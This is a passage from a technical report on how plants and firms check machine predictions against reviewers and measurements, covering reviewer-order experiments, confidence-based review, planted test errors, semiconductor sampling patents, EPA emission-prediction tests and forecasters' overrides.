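In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having experts answer before they see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then change their minds. On findings where experts usually agree, and where the correct answer is therefore most certain, those who answered first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. Across all findings, accuracy was 90 percent for those who answered first and 91 percent for the others. The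 study was too small to show which approach was better.

The radiologists who answered first almost never changed their answers, even though the AI was more accurate. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, which is about 5 percent of the judgements on which they and the AI disagreed. Answering first therefore protected them from some of the AI's errors mainly by leading them to ignore it. Surprisingly, answering first took no longer on average. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

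The order in which reviewers see the AI's recommendation matters more under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. In the larger of their two experiments, with 316 participants, people under time pressure who saw the AI's recommendation first were faster but followed more wrong advice. The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure. In the other experiment, people who had worked against a timer behaved much the same once it was removed, which suggests that reviewers who learn the job during a rush may keep the habits they form then. In both experiments, people who followed wrong advice in the first half tended to do so in the second, which is a reason for a plant to test its reviewers individually and not rely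 on a team average.

Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Taking longer is not enough either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

In a factory, answering first has a use that none of these experiments tested. The plant can measure every part on which the reviewer and the model disagree, so the reviewer doesn't have to change their mind. Suppose an engineer on the coating line estimates thickness from the sensor traces with a standard deviation of 3 micrometres, and software sends a part for measurement if the estimate and the prediction differ by more than 5 micrometres. The software would send about 75 percent of the parts whose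 predictions are 7 micrometres too high, and about 11 percent of those whose predictions are correct. Of the 239 parts that the plausibility check flags each day, the plant would measure about 53 and find 30 of the 40 errors. But engineers may not be able to estimate thickness that well, and a faulty sensor could mislead both the engineer and the model.

### Sending only uncertain outputs to people

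Some systems give a confidence score with each output, so a firm can have people review only the outputs that score below a set threshold. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) calculated how much review this would save in financial services.

Ahuja tested four language models on six document tasks, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund or checking whether an account balance matches its transactions. Each model did each task in three setups, and each of the resulting 72 configurations ran three times. In the first setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the source of each item, state its confidence and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The third added a step in which the model checked its own work.

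To set the threshold, Ahuja took half of the test cases, whose correct answers were known, and looked for a confidence level above which errors would make up no more than 1 percent of all items. Ahuja then applied that threshold to the other half and counted the items below it and the errors remaining above it. The split matters because a threshold chosen and tested on the same cases looks better than it is. In the second setup, reviewing 40 percent of the items would have been enough with knowledge of the actual errors, compared with 49 percent in the realistic test.

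| Setup | Items correct | Share to review | Configurations that kept within the 1 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 percent | 100 percent | 20 of 20 |
| With sources and confidence | 94.8 percent | 49 percent | 17 of 20 |
| With sources, confidence and a self-check | 94.8 percent | 44 percent | 16 of 20 |

The self-check nearly doubled the second setup's running time, reduced review by a small amount, and left slightly more configurations over the limit. The second setup halved the review work, but three of its 20 configurations let through too many errors, and a firm would not know in advance whether its own configuration was one of them.

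The fall from 100 to 49 percent probably overstates what the confidence ratings contribute. Ahuja assumes that without them, people must check everything. But none of the setups made any errors in the fund-term extraction task, and a firm could have learned this from a random sample and stopped full review without any ratings. The ratings also carried almost no information when the models summarised real public filings, where the chance that a correct item had a higher rating than a wrong one was 52 percent, compared with 50 percent for random ratings.

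Other weaknesses limit what a factory can conclude. The work comes from one independent researcher, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. No human reviewers took part, so the calculation assumes that people correct every error they are given. In the second setup, about 5.2 percent of items were wrong. If errors in 1 percent of all items were above the threshold and escaped review, and reviewers caught only 70 percent of the other errors, about 2.3 percent of all items would still be wrong, more than twice the limit.

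Ahuja also discovered that an answer in the answer key was wrong, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. All the automated checks had passed, and Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating a result that seemed implausible.

The main danger of confidence-based review is that wrong outputs with high confidence ratings never reach a reviewer, because the threshold sorts outputs by confidence alone. The calibration cases don't prevent this if conditions change. When the coating line switches to a new paint, the model may be wrong on every part while its confidence ratings stay as high as before.

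A plant that uses such a threshold therefore still needs to measure a random sample of the confident outputs. By the rule of three, about 300 measurements without an error would support a claim that fewer than 1 percent of the confident outputs are wrong. At ten measurements a day, that takes a month.

### Planting known errors

None of these arrangements shows how many errors a plant's own reviewers catch. To measure that, the plant can hide errors among their normal cases and count how many they find. Airport security does this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. The study that hid 50 cancers among radiologists' normal mammograms used the same idea.

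In a related practice from non-destructive testing, which looks for flaws without damaging the part, inspectors examine test pieces with cracks of known size, and their employer works out the detection rate for each size. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, an inspector who finds all 29 similar cracks in a test has shown with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate is at least 90 percent ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). But artificial cracks may be easier to find than real ones, so the result applies only to flaws that resemble those in the test.

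*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a protocol for designing such tests. The examiner starts with a verified case and makes a copy in which exactly one fact is wrong. Having the reviewer assess both versions shows whether they detect the error and whether they raise doubts about sound work. Lavinda tested the free version of ChatGPT instead of people, asking it to evaluate results from a chemistry experiment. ChatGPT found three of five planted errors when asked neutrally, and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what.

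Five errors in one chemistry exercise provide little evidence about ChatGPT and none about human reviewers, but the design has two useful lessons for a plant. First, a hint that something is wrong can change the result, so reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests. Second, detection and correction should be scored separately. In one case ChatGPT recognised that the scale of the experiment was wrong but kept a conclusion that no longer held at the correct scale. A plant's reviewer could likewise spot a wrong thickness and replace it with another wrong value.

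Suppose 20 wrong predictions are planted on the coating line over several weeks and the reviewers find 14. The estimated detection rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 46 to 88 percent. If the reviewers found 30 real errors in the same period, the estimate implies that there were about 43 in total and that they missed 13. Across the interval, the number missed ranges from about four to 36.

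The estimate is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of large errors and 40 percent of small ones. If 12 of the 20 planted errors are large and eight are small, reviewers will find 14 on average, or 70 percent. But if only one real error in ten is large, they will catch 45 percent of errors in normal work, and planting more errors in the same proportions would not reveal the difference.

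Realistic errors are hard to invent. The simplest method is to change a correct prediction, for example from 43 micrometres to 50, but the sensor traces will still fit 43, which gives an attentive engineer a clue. In a genuine error, the model calculated the wrong value from the traces, so they may well seem to support it. Past errors that the plant found by random measurement, presented with their original traces and maintenance notes, make better test cases. Errors that reviewers found are a poor choice because they leave out the kinds that reviewers miss.

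Planting errors adds little reviewing time, since 20 cases at 30 seconds each take ten minutes. Preparing the cases takes longer. The factory must also make sure that nobody scraps a part, changes a setting or retrains the model because of a planted value.

### Asking a second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one missed, but only if the two don't make the same mistakes. In See's experiment with weapons inspectors, a second inspection of doubtful parts was not an effective way to improve accuracy. The benefit may be even smaller if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the part.

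The veterinary experiment offers indirect evidence, because the radiologists saw an AI's output rather than a colleague's. Fogliato and colleagues measured how much the radiologists agreed with one another using *Fleiss' kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.55 among those who saw the AI's output at once and 0.49 among those who answered before seeing it. Seeing the same answer seems to have increased agreement, but the two groups were about equally accurate. If two reviewers have both seen the model's prediction, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

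An earlier answer can also influence judgements that don't involve images. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which wrong advice from a supposed AI affected people's judgements of defendants in criminal cases.

None of these experiments showed people a colleague's answer, and people may defer to a colleague more or less than to an AI. But deference could make a second review much less useful. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70 percent of errors would together catch 91 percent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only a fifth of the errors the first missed, the total falls to 76 percent. Hiding the first verdict would require only a change to the software.

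Reviewers who decide for themselves when to ask for a second opinion may not ask when one would help. In the veterinary experiment, radiologists who had answered first were less likely to want a colleague's view when they disagreed with the AI. A plant would do better to set a rule for which parts get a second review, and to measure any part on which the two reviewers disagree.

A plant can also use planted errors to test how much its reviewers defer to each other. It could mark 200 planted errors as approved by a first reviewer, then show that approval to the second reviewer in a random half of the cases. If showing the approval cut detection from 70 to 50 percent, a test of this size would probably reveal the drop.

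## Records of predictions compared with measurements

A plant that can measure a doubtful item need not rely on a reviewer's opinion, but it must decide which items to measure. Semiconductor factories have developed detailed rules for this choice. US law sets a timetable for checking emission predictions.

### Measuring one wafer in 25

Most semiconductor and display factories measure one item in every $N$, such as one wafer in 25, according to *Metrology sampling method and computer program product thereof* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a patent held by National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. Staff treat the result as representative of the whole group because they assume that nothing goes wrong abruptly between measurements. If a tool develops a fault just after a measured wafer, the factory processes 24 more wafers before it measures another. Virtual metrology predicts the values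 of those 24, and the factory uses the measured wafer to check and update the model.

Measuring at a fixed interval can mean always measuring the same position in a batch. *Method for evaluating reliance level of a virtual metrology system* (Cheng, Chen and Su, 2009) describes cassettes of 25 wafers, of which the factory usually measures the first. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* covers about 14 production runs of a light sensor. A wafer's position in the run substantially affected how strongly the sensor amplified current, but the direction of the effect differed between runs. Measuring a randomly chosen wafer from each cassette would, over time, reveal such an effect, which measuring the same position every time would never do, and it would need no extra measurements.

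About half of the variation in that study was between runs. In that case, 25 wafers from one run give about as much information about the long-term average as two wafers from different runs, because the effective sample size is $25/(1+24\times0.5)=1.9$. If a model's errors follow the same pattern, a plant should spread its measurements over many runs to estimate the average error.

### When two models agree

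Cheng, Chen and Su wanted to tell factories how far to trust a prediction for a wafer that nobody measures. Their system trains two different models on the same past wafers, such as a neural network, which makes the prediction, and a linear regression, which serves as a comparison. It draws a normal curve around each model's output, with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the past measurements. The *reliance index* is the area where the two curves overlap. For predictions $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, this works out as

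$RI = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat y_1-\hat y_2|}{2\sigma}\right)$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The index is 1 if the models agree exactly and approaches 0 as they move apart.

On the coating line, $\sigma$ is 3 micrometres. If the neural network predicts 53 and the regression predicts 50, the index is $2\Phi(-0.5)=0.62$. The threshold is the index when the models differ by the largest error the plant will accept. If that error is 5 micrometres, the threshold is $2\Phi(-0.83)=0.40$, so the prediction passes. If the regression had predicted 47, the index would be 0.32 and the prediction would fail.

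The index is therefore another way to express the difference between the two models, and a prediction fails exactly when they differ by more than the accepted error. In the patent's example, the accepted error is 3 percent of the average value, which gives a threshold of 0.567.

The two models can agree and both be wrong. They learn from the same sensor data and past measurements, so both may predict 50 for a part whose true value is 43, which gives a perfect reliance index of 1. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that using a second model in place of a measurement may cause unavoidable errors in the index, and they add another index to compensate.

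This *global similarity index* measures how far a wafer's process data lie from the training data. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how the sensors normally vary together. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.9 and both read 1.5 standard deviations above normal, the squared distance is 2.4. If one reads 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, it is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The index can therefore reveal a faulty sensor whose readings no longer vary with those of its neighbours, but it cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the sensor readings, such as a thinner batch of paint.

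The system in the patent uses the two indices to show a coloured light for each wafer. In the patent's example, the factory trained the models on 100 wafers, measured the first wafer of the next cassette and predicted the other 24. The light was green for 21 of these because the models agreed and the process data resembled the training data. It was red for two wafers because the models disagreed and the data were unusual. It was blue for one because the models agreed but the data were unusual, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a warning against overconfidence. The factory did not measure the 24 wafers, so the example shows which predictions the system would flag but not whether those predictions were wrong.

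### The decision to measure or skip

The 2017 patent adds two indices of data quality. The *process data quality index* condenses a wafer's sensor readings into a few main components and tests whether they look abnormal. The *metrology data quality index* checks a new measurement against earlier measurements of wafers with similar process data. For each wafer, the software works through a series of questions and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

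| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has the tool just been idle, for example for more than a day? | Measure |
| Is this at least wafer number $N+p$ since the last measurement, where $p$ might be 5? | Measure |
| Has someone just maintained, repaired or adjusted the tool? | Measure |
| Do the process data look abnormal? | Skip |
| Is this at least wafer number $N$ since the last measurement? | Measure |
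| Are the reliance and similarity indices both acceptable? | Skip |
| Did the wafers just before this one (one or three of them) also fail? | Measure; if not, skip |

The fourth question means that a wafer with abnormal process data normally goes unmeasured, even when it is due for measurement. Cheng and colleagues want the measurements mainly to update the model. If a sensor has failed, pairing its readings with a measured thickness would introduce a false relationship into the model, so the software waits for the next wafer with normal data.

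This protects the model but may put the product at risk, because abnormal readings can also come from a real fault in the process. In that case, the factory skips the wafer that most needs measuring. With $N=25$ and $p=5$, the second question limits the gap to 29 unmeasured wafers, but the patent calls this step optional. Without it, a lasting sensor fault could suspend measurements until the tool stands idle or someone services it. A plant can avoid the conflict by measuring the wafer anyway and leaving the result out of the training data.

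The last question makes the scheme insensitive to isolated errors. If a wafer fails the reliance or similarity index but the one before it passed, the software treats the failure as probable noise and does not request a measurement. The scheme therefore checks for lasting changes in the tool. To catch single bad wafers, a plant needs a different rule, such as measuring every wafer whose two predictions disagree.

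The check on the measurement itself could also hide drift. If a new paint gives a thinner coating at the same pressure and spraying time, the first correct measurement will differ from earlier measurements of parts with similar process data. If the difference is large enough, the metrology data quality index will flag the measurement as abnormal, and the system will exclude it from the model and require another. That one will look abnormal for the same reason. A series of rejected measurements should therefore lead someone to investigate the model as well as the gauge.

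### Changing the sampling rate

The 2019 patent *Metrology sampling method with sampling rate decision scheme*, by Cheng, Chen and colleagues, uses the measured errors to set $N$, where one wafer in every $N$ is measured. In its example, the software raises $N$ by one after five measured wafers if their average and maximum errors are small, and lowers it by one as soon as the average error reaches a limit. A single very large error does not change the rate immediately, but a second one does. After maintenance, $N$ returns to a default value if it was above that. For one deposition process, the default is 4 and the maximum is 6, so the factory would measure at least one wafer in six, much more than the customary one in 25.

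Changing the measurement rate one step at a time is cautious when a model performs well, because a factory must process at least 1,275 wafers to go from measuring one wafer in 10 to one in 25. It is much less cautious when a model fails, because the rate also rises slowly. If every prediction suddenly became wrong at $N=25$, and no other index reacted, the factory would process 310 wafers before the rate reached one in five. Engineers would probably intervene after the first few bad comparisons, but a plant could also program a larger step, such as returning immediately to measuring every wafer.

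In both patents, Cheng and colleagues claim that their method greatly lowers the sampling rate while keeping the predictions accurate. Measured errors alone would be weak evidence for this, because the software selects which wafers to measure. The 2019 patent also has an optional step that leaves a wafer out of the error calculation if it fails any of the four indices, so the recorded errors then come only from wafers that passed all four. A fair test would be to measure a random sample of the wafers that the software would skip and compare their errors with the recorded ones.

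Another approach bases the decision to measure on cost. *A sampling decision system for semiconductor manufacturing* (2014) describes a system that calculates the expected value of the information a measurement would provide, and selects a wafer for measurement only when the risk justifies it. Suppose a measurement costs €20 and passing a faulty wafer costs €1,000. The factory would skip the measurement if the chance of a fault were 1 percent, because the expected loss would be €10, but would measure at 5 percent, when the expected loss would be €50.

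The paper tests the approach on simulations and on real data from chemical vapour deposition, a process that grows thin films from gases. Because the estimated chance of a fault depends on the virtual metrology model, the approach has the same weakness as confidence-based review. The factory therefore still needs to measure some randomly chosen items that seem safe.

### What drift did to two sets of wafers

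The wafer study with Samsung shows that an early comparison can be very misleading. Choi and colleagues predicted the size of etched features using two etching data sets, one of 899 wafers and the other of 5,798. Sensor readings rose gradually over time, and the measured sizes also tended to increase from month to month. The team put the wafers in chronological order and used the first 30 percent to train and adjust the models, the next 10 percent to test them, and the last 60 percent for a final test.

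They compared fixed models with models that learn from each new measurement, including their own method, GRAPE. It keeps a fixed linear model and adds corrections based on recent errors. The table gives the root mean square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses:

| Model | First set, next 10 percent | First set, last 60 percent | Second set, next 10 percent | Second set, last 60 percent |
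|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | 0.17 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Fixed transformer (a neural network) | 0.18 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GRAPE, updated after every wafer | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the first data set, updating the model made almost no difference at the beginning, but on the later wafers the fixed models' errors were about six times as large as GRAPE's. A factory that had stopped comparing predictions with measurements early on could reasonably have decided that a fixed model was good enough. The more complex fixed model did no better than the linear one, so a more sophisticated model would not have removed the need for new measurements.

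Much of the improvement came from correcting a shared offset. When the team removed the part of GRAPE that tracks average errors overall and for each machine and chamber, the error on the later wafers rose from 0.21 to 1.23, nearly as high as without any updates. This is encouraging for plants that take few measurements, because averaging a few differences between predictions and measurements can reveal an offset.

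On the second data set, GRAPE accounted for only about 21 percent of the variation in the later wafers, even with a measurement after every wafer. Frequent comparisons with measurements can show that such a model is poor and remove some of its bias, but the sensor data may not contain enough information to predict each wafer well.

The test also gave the updated models more measurements than most factories could. After each prediction, the model received the true value before predicting the next wafer. A factory with all these measurements would have little need for the predictions, except to get results sooner.

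Correcting a model takes longer when technicians measure only a sample of parts. Suppose a model on the coating line suddenly predicts 3 micrometres too high, and each measurement removes half of the remaining bias. Three measurements reduce the bias to less than 0.4 micrometres. This takes three parts if technicians measure every part, but 75 if they measure one in 25. Predictions for the first 25 of those parts have the full bias, the next 25 half of it and the last 25 a quarter. Under steady drift, the remaining error grows in proportion to the number of parts between measurements.

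GRAPE's results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what updating can achieve than to a forecast for a factory that measures only a sample of its wafers. Researchers could get a more realistic figure from the same data by giving the model only every 25th measurement. In the first data set, that would leave about 22 measurements for the last 60 percent of the wafers.

### Scheduled tests of emission predictions

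Companies that predict their emissions have less freedom to decide when to compare predictions with measurements. EPA's *Performance Specification 16 for Predictive Emissions Monitoring Systems* (2009) introduced the US test procedure, which is still in the online federal regulations (eCFR). Before using a system, the operator must compare its predictions with reference measurements at three operating levels. A system that only reports emissions above a limit needs at least nine test runs, three at each level. A system that must show continual compliance needs at least 27, nine at each level. EPA then requires quarterly audits and a fuller test every year.

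The main result is the *relative accuracy*, which is really a measure of error, so lower is better:

$RA = \frac{|\bar d| + t_{0.025}\,S_d/\sqrt{n}}{\overline{RM}} \times 100\%$

Here $\overline{RM}$ is the mean reference measurement, and $\bar d$, $S_d$, $n$ and $t_{0.025}$ have the same meaning as in EPA's bias test. Suppose nine runs have a mean reference measurement of 50 parts per million, and differences with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. For nine runs, $t_{0.025}$ is 2.306, so the relative accuracy is $(2+2.306)/50$, or 8.6 percent. This would meet even the 10 percent limit for concentrations above 100 parts per million. EPA uses a sliding scale for lower concentrations.

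The second term in the numerator is a margin for chance, so an operator with few or inconsistent measurements gets a worse score. If 27 runs had the same mean difference and standard deviation, the margin would fall from 2.3 to 1.2 parts per million, and the relative accuracy would improve to 6.4 percent. The longer test would also show that the system is biased, because the mean difference of 2 parts per million would then exceed the margin.

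Relative accuracy alone doesn't show that a model tracks changes in emissions. If the reference measurements varied around 50 with a standard deviation of 3, a model that always predicted 52 would also score 8.6 percent. Testing at three operating levels makes a constant prediction less likely to pass, because emissions usually change with the load. For compliance systems, EPA also requires a correlation test between predictions and measurements, which a constant prediction would fail, and an *F-test*, which compares how much the two sets of values vary.

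EPA (2016) clarified that quarterly audits of a system for reporting excess emissions don't need to cover all three loads. A model that has become inaccurate only at low load could therefore pass an audit at high load and remain in use until the yearly test. The minimum audit, three half-hour runs, covers less than 0.1 percent of a quarter for a plant that runs continuously. That is enough to find a large constant bias at the tested load, but it will almost certainly miss a fault that lasts a few hours. Between tests, the operator depends on the daily sensor checks and the limits on the model's inputs.

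### Parallel testing of medicines

Drug makers can use predictions to decide whether to release a batch of tablets. A near-infrared instrument shines light on a tablet, and a model estimates the amount of active ingredient from the wavelengths the tablet absorbs. The traditional laboratory test dissolves the tablet and separates its ingredients. In *parallel testing*, the manufacturer uses both methods for a time and compares the results before relying on the predictions.

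A schedule might require laboratory tests on the first 30 batches and then on one batch in ten. By the rule of three, 30 batches without a serious disagreement suggest that the model is wrong on fewer than about 10 percent of batches. This is modest evidence for giving up most laboratory tests, especially if all 30 batches used ingredients from the same supplier. Once only one batch in ten is tested, a sudden fault in the model could affect nine batches before the next test. The manufacturer should therefore return to testing every batch after a failed comparison, a change of supplier or a repair to the instrument.

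A manufacturer needs fewer comparisons to estimate a model's bias if the laboratory tests the same tablet the model assessed, which is possible because near-infrared light doesn't damage the tablet. Suppose the difference between the prediction and the laboratory result has a standard deviation of 1 percent on a single tablet, while the content of different tablets has a standard deviation of 2 percent. If the laboratory tests a different tablet from the same batch, the standard deviation of the difference rises to $\sqrt{1^2+2^2+2^2}=3$ percent, and the manufacturer would need nine times as many comparisons for the same precision.

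### Wrong pairs and uncertain references

A factory can also compare a prediction with a measurement of the wrong item. In semiconductor production, the recipe may belong to a batch, the sensor data to a wafer, and the final measurement to a single chip. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* describes faulty links between these levels as the most important failures in such data, and introduces a score for how well the records match.

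A few mismatched records can distort an estimated error rate. Suppose the coating line's software sometimes pairs a measurement with the prediction for another part. If thickness has a standard deviation of 3 micrometres and the model's error has a standard deviation of 1 micrometre, about 25 percent of these mismatched pairs will differ by more than 5 micrometres and be counted as errors. If 2 percent of the records are mismatched, they will add about 0.5 percentage points to the apparent error rate, as much as the model's true error rate on that line.

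If some predictions are randomly paired with measurements of the wrong parts, the average difference hardly changes, so the same records could give a plant an accurate estimate of bias but a badly inflated error rate. If a counting error has shifted all the records by one part, engineers can find it by pairing each measurement with the prediction for the part before or after it and checking whether agreement clearly improves.

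Even a correctly matched reference measurement is uncertain. If the differences between predictions and measurements have a standard deviation of 1 micrometre, and the gauge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 micrometres, the model's error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2-0.5^2}=0.87$ micrometres, provided the model's and gauge's errors are independent. Ignoring the gauge's error would somewhat overstate the model's error. Technicians would still miss a constant bias that the model learned from the same gauge unless they checked the gauge against a standard of known thickness or a different instrument.

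Uncertainty also affects which parts a plant can safely accept. Schmitt (2024), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, explains that the international standard ISO 14253-1 narrows the permitted range at both ends by the measurement uncertainty, usually twice the standard deviation. Suppose the coating must be between 44 and 56 micrometres thick. With a gauge whose standard deviation is 0.5 micrometres, the plant can safely accept parts that measure between 45 and 55. With a prediction whose standard deviation is 0.87 micrometres, it can accept only parts predicted to be between about 45.7 and 54.3.

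With an average thickness of 50 and a standard deviation of 3, about one part in ten would fall outside the gauge's narrower range, and one in six would fall outside the prediction's. That is more than 1,500 parts a day on the coating line, but technicians can measure only 50. The plant would have to improve the model, make the coating more uniform or accept a greater risk near the limits.

Schmitt argues that predictions can replace measurements in established quality control only if their uncertainty is known, and that most models give only a single value. He proposes probabilistic models, which provide an uncertainty with each prediction. A plant would still have to test these uncertainties against measurements, since they can be wrong too.

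### Sealing the reference before the comparison

People who know what a model predicted may treat the reference measurement differently. A technician who expects 50 micrometres may repeat a measurement of 43 but accept one of 49. Suppose 30 percent of comparisons fail because of random measurement noise. If technicians repeat each failed measurement and keep only the second result, the recorded failure rate drops to 9 percent, even though neither the model nor the gauge has improved.

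In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) kept the reference results hidden during a laboratory study. They used secondary ion mass spectrometry, which fires ions at a surface and identifies the particles that come off, destroying the measured spot. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 5 ran 35 measurements on four tungsten oxide films in 8.1 hours, adjusting the settings and deciding which measurements to repeat. As it worked, it also estimated how fast the beam wore away each film relative to the others.

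The team had already determined these rates by measuring crater depths with an atomic force microscope. They withheld the results from the agent, along with the composition of each film and its place in the holder. They started a new session for the agent, removed documents based on earlier measurements of the films and blocked access to old data. They opened the reference results only after the agent had finished its analysis.

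The agent's estimated rates agreed with those from the microscope to within 1.05 percent, inside the 3 percent limit the team had set beforehand. The agent also correctly ranked the four films by how much of a rare form of oxygen they contained. A random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting that order right.

The agreement between the rates doesn't rule out an error that changed every rate by the same percentage, because the team fitted a single conversion factor to all four films. The operator also knew which film was which and wrote the predictions after making the reference measurements. The agent didn't see the answers, but the operator could still have chosen tests that the agent was likely to pass.

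The study handled repeated measurements well. The agent rejected five of the 35 measurements, three because they had too few or too many data points and two because of a fault in the ion source. The team had approved the quality rules in advance, and the agent couldn't see whether a rejected result agreed with the reference.

A plant can use the same approach without an AI agent. The software records each prediction and hides it until the technician has entered the measurement. Engineers decide beforehand what difference is acceptable and when a measurement may be repeated, and they keep every result, including those they reject. If the person who sets the limits hasn't seen the data, the comparison avoids the main weakness of the tungsten oxide study.

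## Records of experts reviewing and overriding predictions

When an engineer replaces a predicted value, the plant can find out whether the change helped only if it keeps the original prediction and later learns the true value. This is impossible if the software stores only the final number or if workers scrap the part without measuring it.

Companies that forecast sales often have better records, because they can compare every forecast with actual sales within weeks. Their usual measure is *forecast value added*, the error before a human change minus the error after it, so a positive value means the change helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a proposed design for forecasting drug sales, would keep every version of a forecast for this purpose, from the simple baseline to the published figure. It also warns against ranking reviewers by their errors, because some reviewers may get the hardest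 cases. If one planner forecasts new products and another forecasts established ones, the first will probably have larger errors even if she is the better planner. Overridden forecasts may also be the harder ones, so large errors among them do not show that the overrides caused those errors.

### Planners at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies: a retailer and makers of medicines, food and cleaning products. Each company's software predicted a product's sales in the next period from its past sales. Planners then changed some of the forecasts, usually after meeting with sales, marketing and production staff. The companies had kept both versions, so the researchers could see what the error would have been without the changes.

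*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports how often planners changed the forecasts at each company. They changed 63 percent at the medicine maker, 92 percent at the food company and 61 percent at the maker of cleaning products. At the retailer, they changed 14 percent in one group of products and 8 percent in another. The retailer supplied most of the data, so the overall share was only 19 percent.

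The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales, for the forecasts that planners changed. The averages leave out the most extreme values.

| Planners' change | Manufacturers, before | Manufacturers, after | Retailer, before | Retailer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, average error | 29.1 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Upward, median error | 20.2 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Downward, average error | 46.9 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 28.5 |
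| Downward, median error | 20.7 | 15.7 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

At the manufacturers, upward changes made the median error smaller but the average error larger, which means that a few very bad changes outweighed many slightly helpful ones. Downward changes reduced both. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' overall improvement at 3.6 percentage points, combining an improvement of 20.3 points on 3,392 downward changes with a loss of 10.5 points on 4,013 upward ones. They add that a ban on upward changes would have raised the improvement to more than 20 points, but that figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners changed, the improvement would have been about 9 points.

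Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor upward changes to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. Part of the difference may come from how they measured errors. A forecast of 100 for a product that sells 50 is 100 percent off, while a forecast of 50 for a product that sells 100 is 50 percent off, so percentage errors make low forecasts look better. But planners at the manufacturers also moved the forecast in the wrong direction more often when they raised it (34 percent of the time) than when they lowered it (28 percent), and this comparison does not depend on percentage errors.

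Actual sales are also an imperfect reference. *Predictably Unpredictable?*, a study of seasonal products, points out that frequent stockouts distort sales records. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company then stocks too little, low sales will seem to confirm the planner's judgement.

The retailer's results look very poor, but Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often estimating how much stock the company needed to avoid running out, rather than the most likely sales, and calling that figure a forecast. The same confusion could arise on the coating line. If an engineer changes a predicted thickness from 46 to 43 micrometres just to make sure that someone measures the part, and the part turns out to be 46 micrometres thick, the record will show an override that made the prediction worse. An override form should therefore have separate fields for the engineer's best estimate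 and the action the engineer wants.

### Why large changes help more than small ones

Suppose the software's forecast misses actual sales by $e$ units, and a planner changes it by $a$ units. A change in the wrong direction increases the error by $a$, while one in the right direction reduces it only if $a$ is less than $2e$, because a larger change overshoots actual sales by more than the original miss. If $a$ is no larger than $e$ and the change has a probability $q$ of going in the right direction, it reduces the error by an average of $a(2q-1)$.

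Fildes and colleagues split each company's forecast changes into a smaller and a larger half, measured relative to the original forecast. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 55 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones went in the right direction, compared with 63 and 79 percent of downward changes. If a planner has a 55 percent chance of choosing the right direction ($q=0.55$), raising a forecast from 500 to 510 units reduces the error by an average of one unit, which is hardly worth the time. At the medicine maker, adjusting forecasts took 17 meetings and about 80 person-hours a month.

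Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to what planners know. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have reliable information that the software lacks, such as a coming sales promotion. Small changes are often hedges based on weak information, or reactions to random movements in a sales graph. Planners may make some only to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people change more of the forecasts they see early in a meeting, and accept the later ones with little scrutiny when they get tired.

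Banning small changes would save companies time, but it did not make forecasts more accurate when Fildes and colleagues tested it on later data. When they undid the smaller half of the manufacturers' changes, the average error rose from 29.8 to 36.0 percent for downward changes and from 42.5 to 45.1 percent for upward ones. The median error stayed almost the same for downward changes and fell slightly for upward ones, so the increases in average error probably came from a few products with very low sales. For example, if the software predicts 1,000 units and the company sells 50, lowering the forecast by only 10 percent removes 200 percentage points of error.

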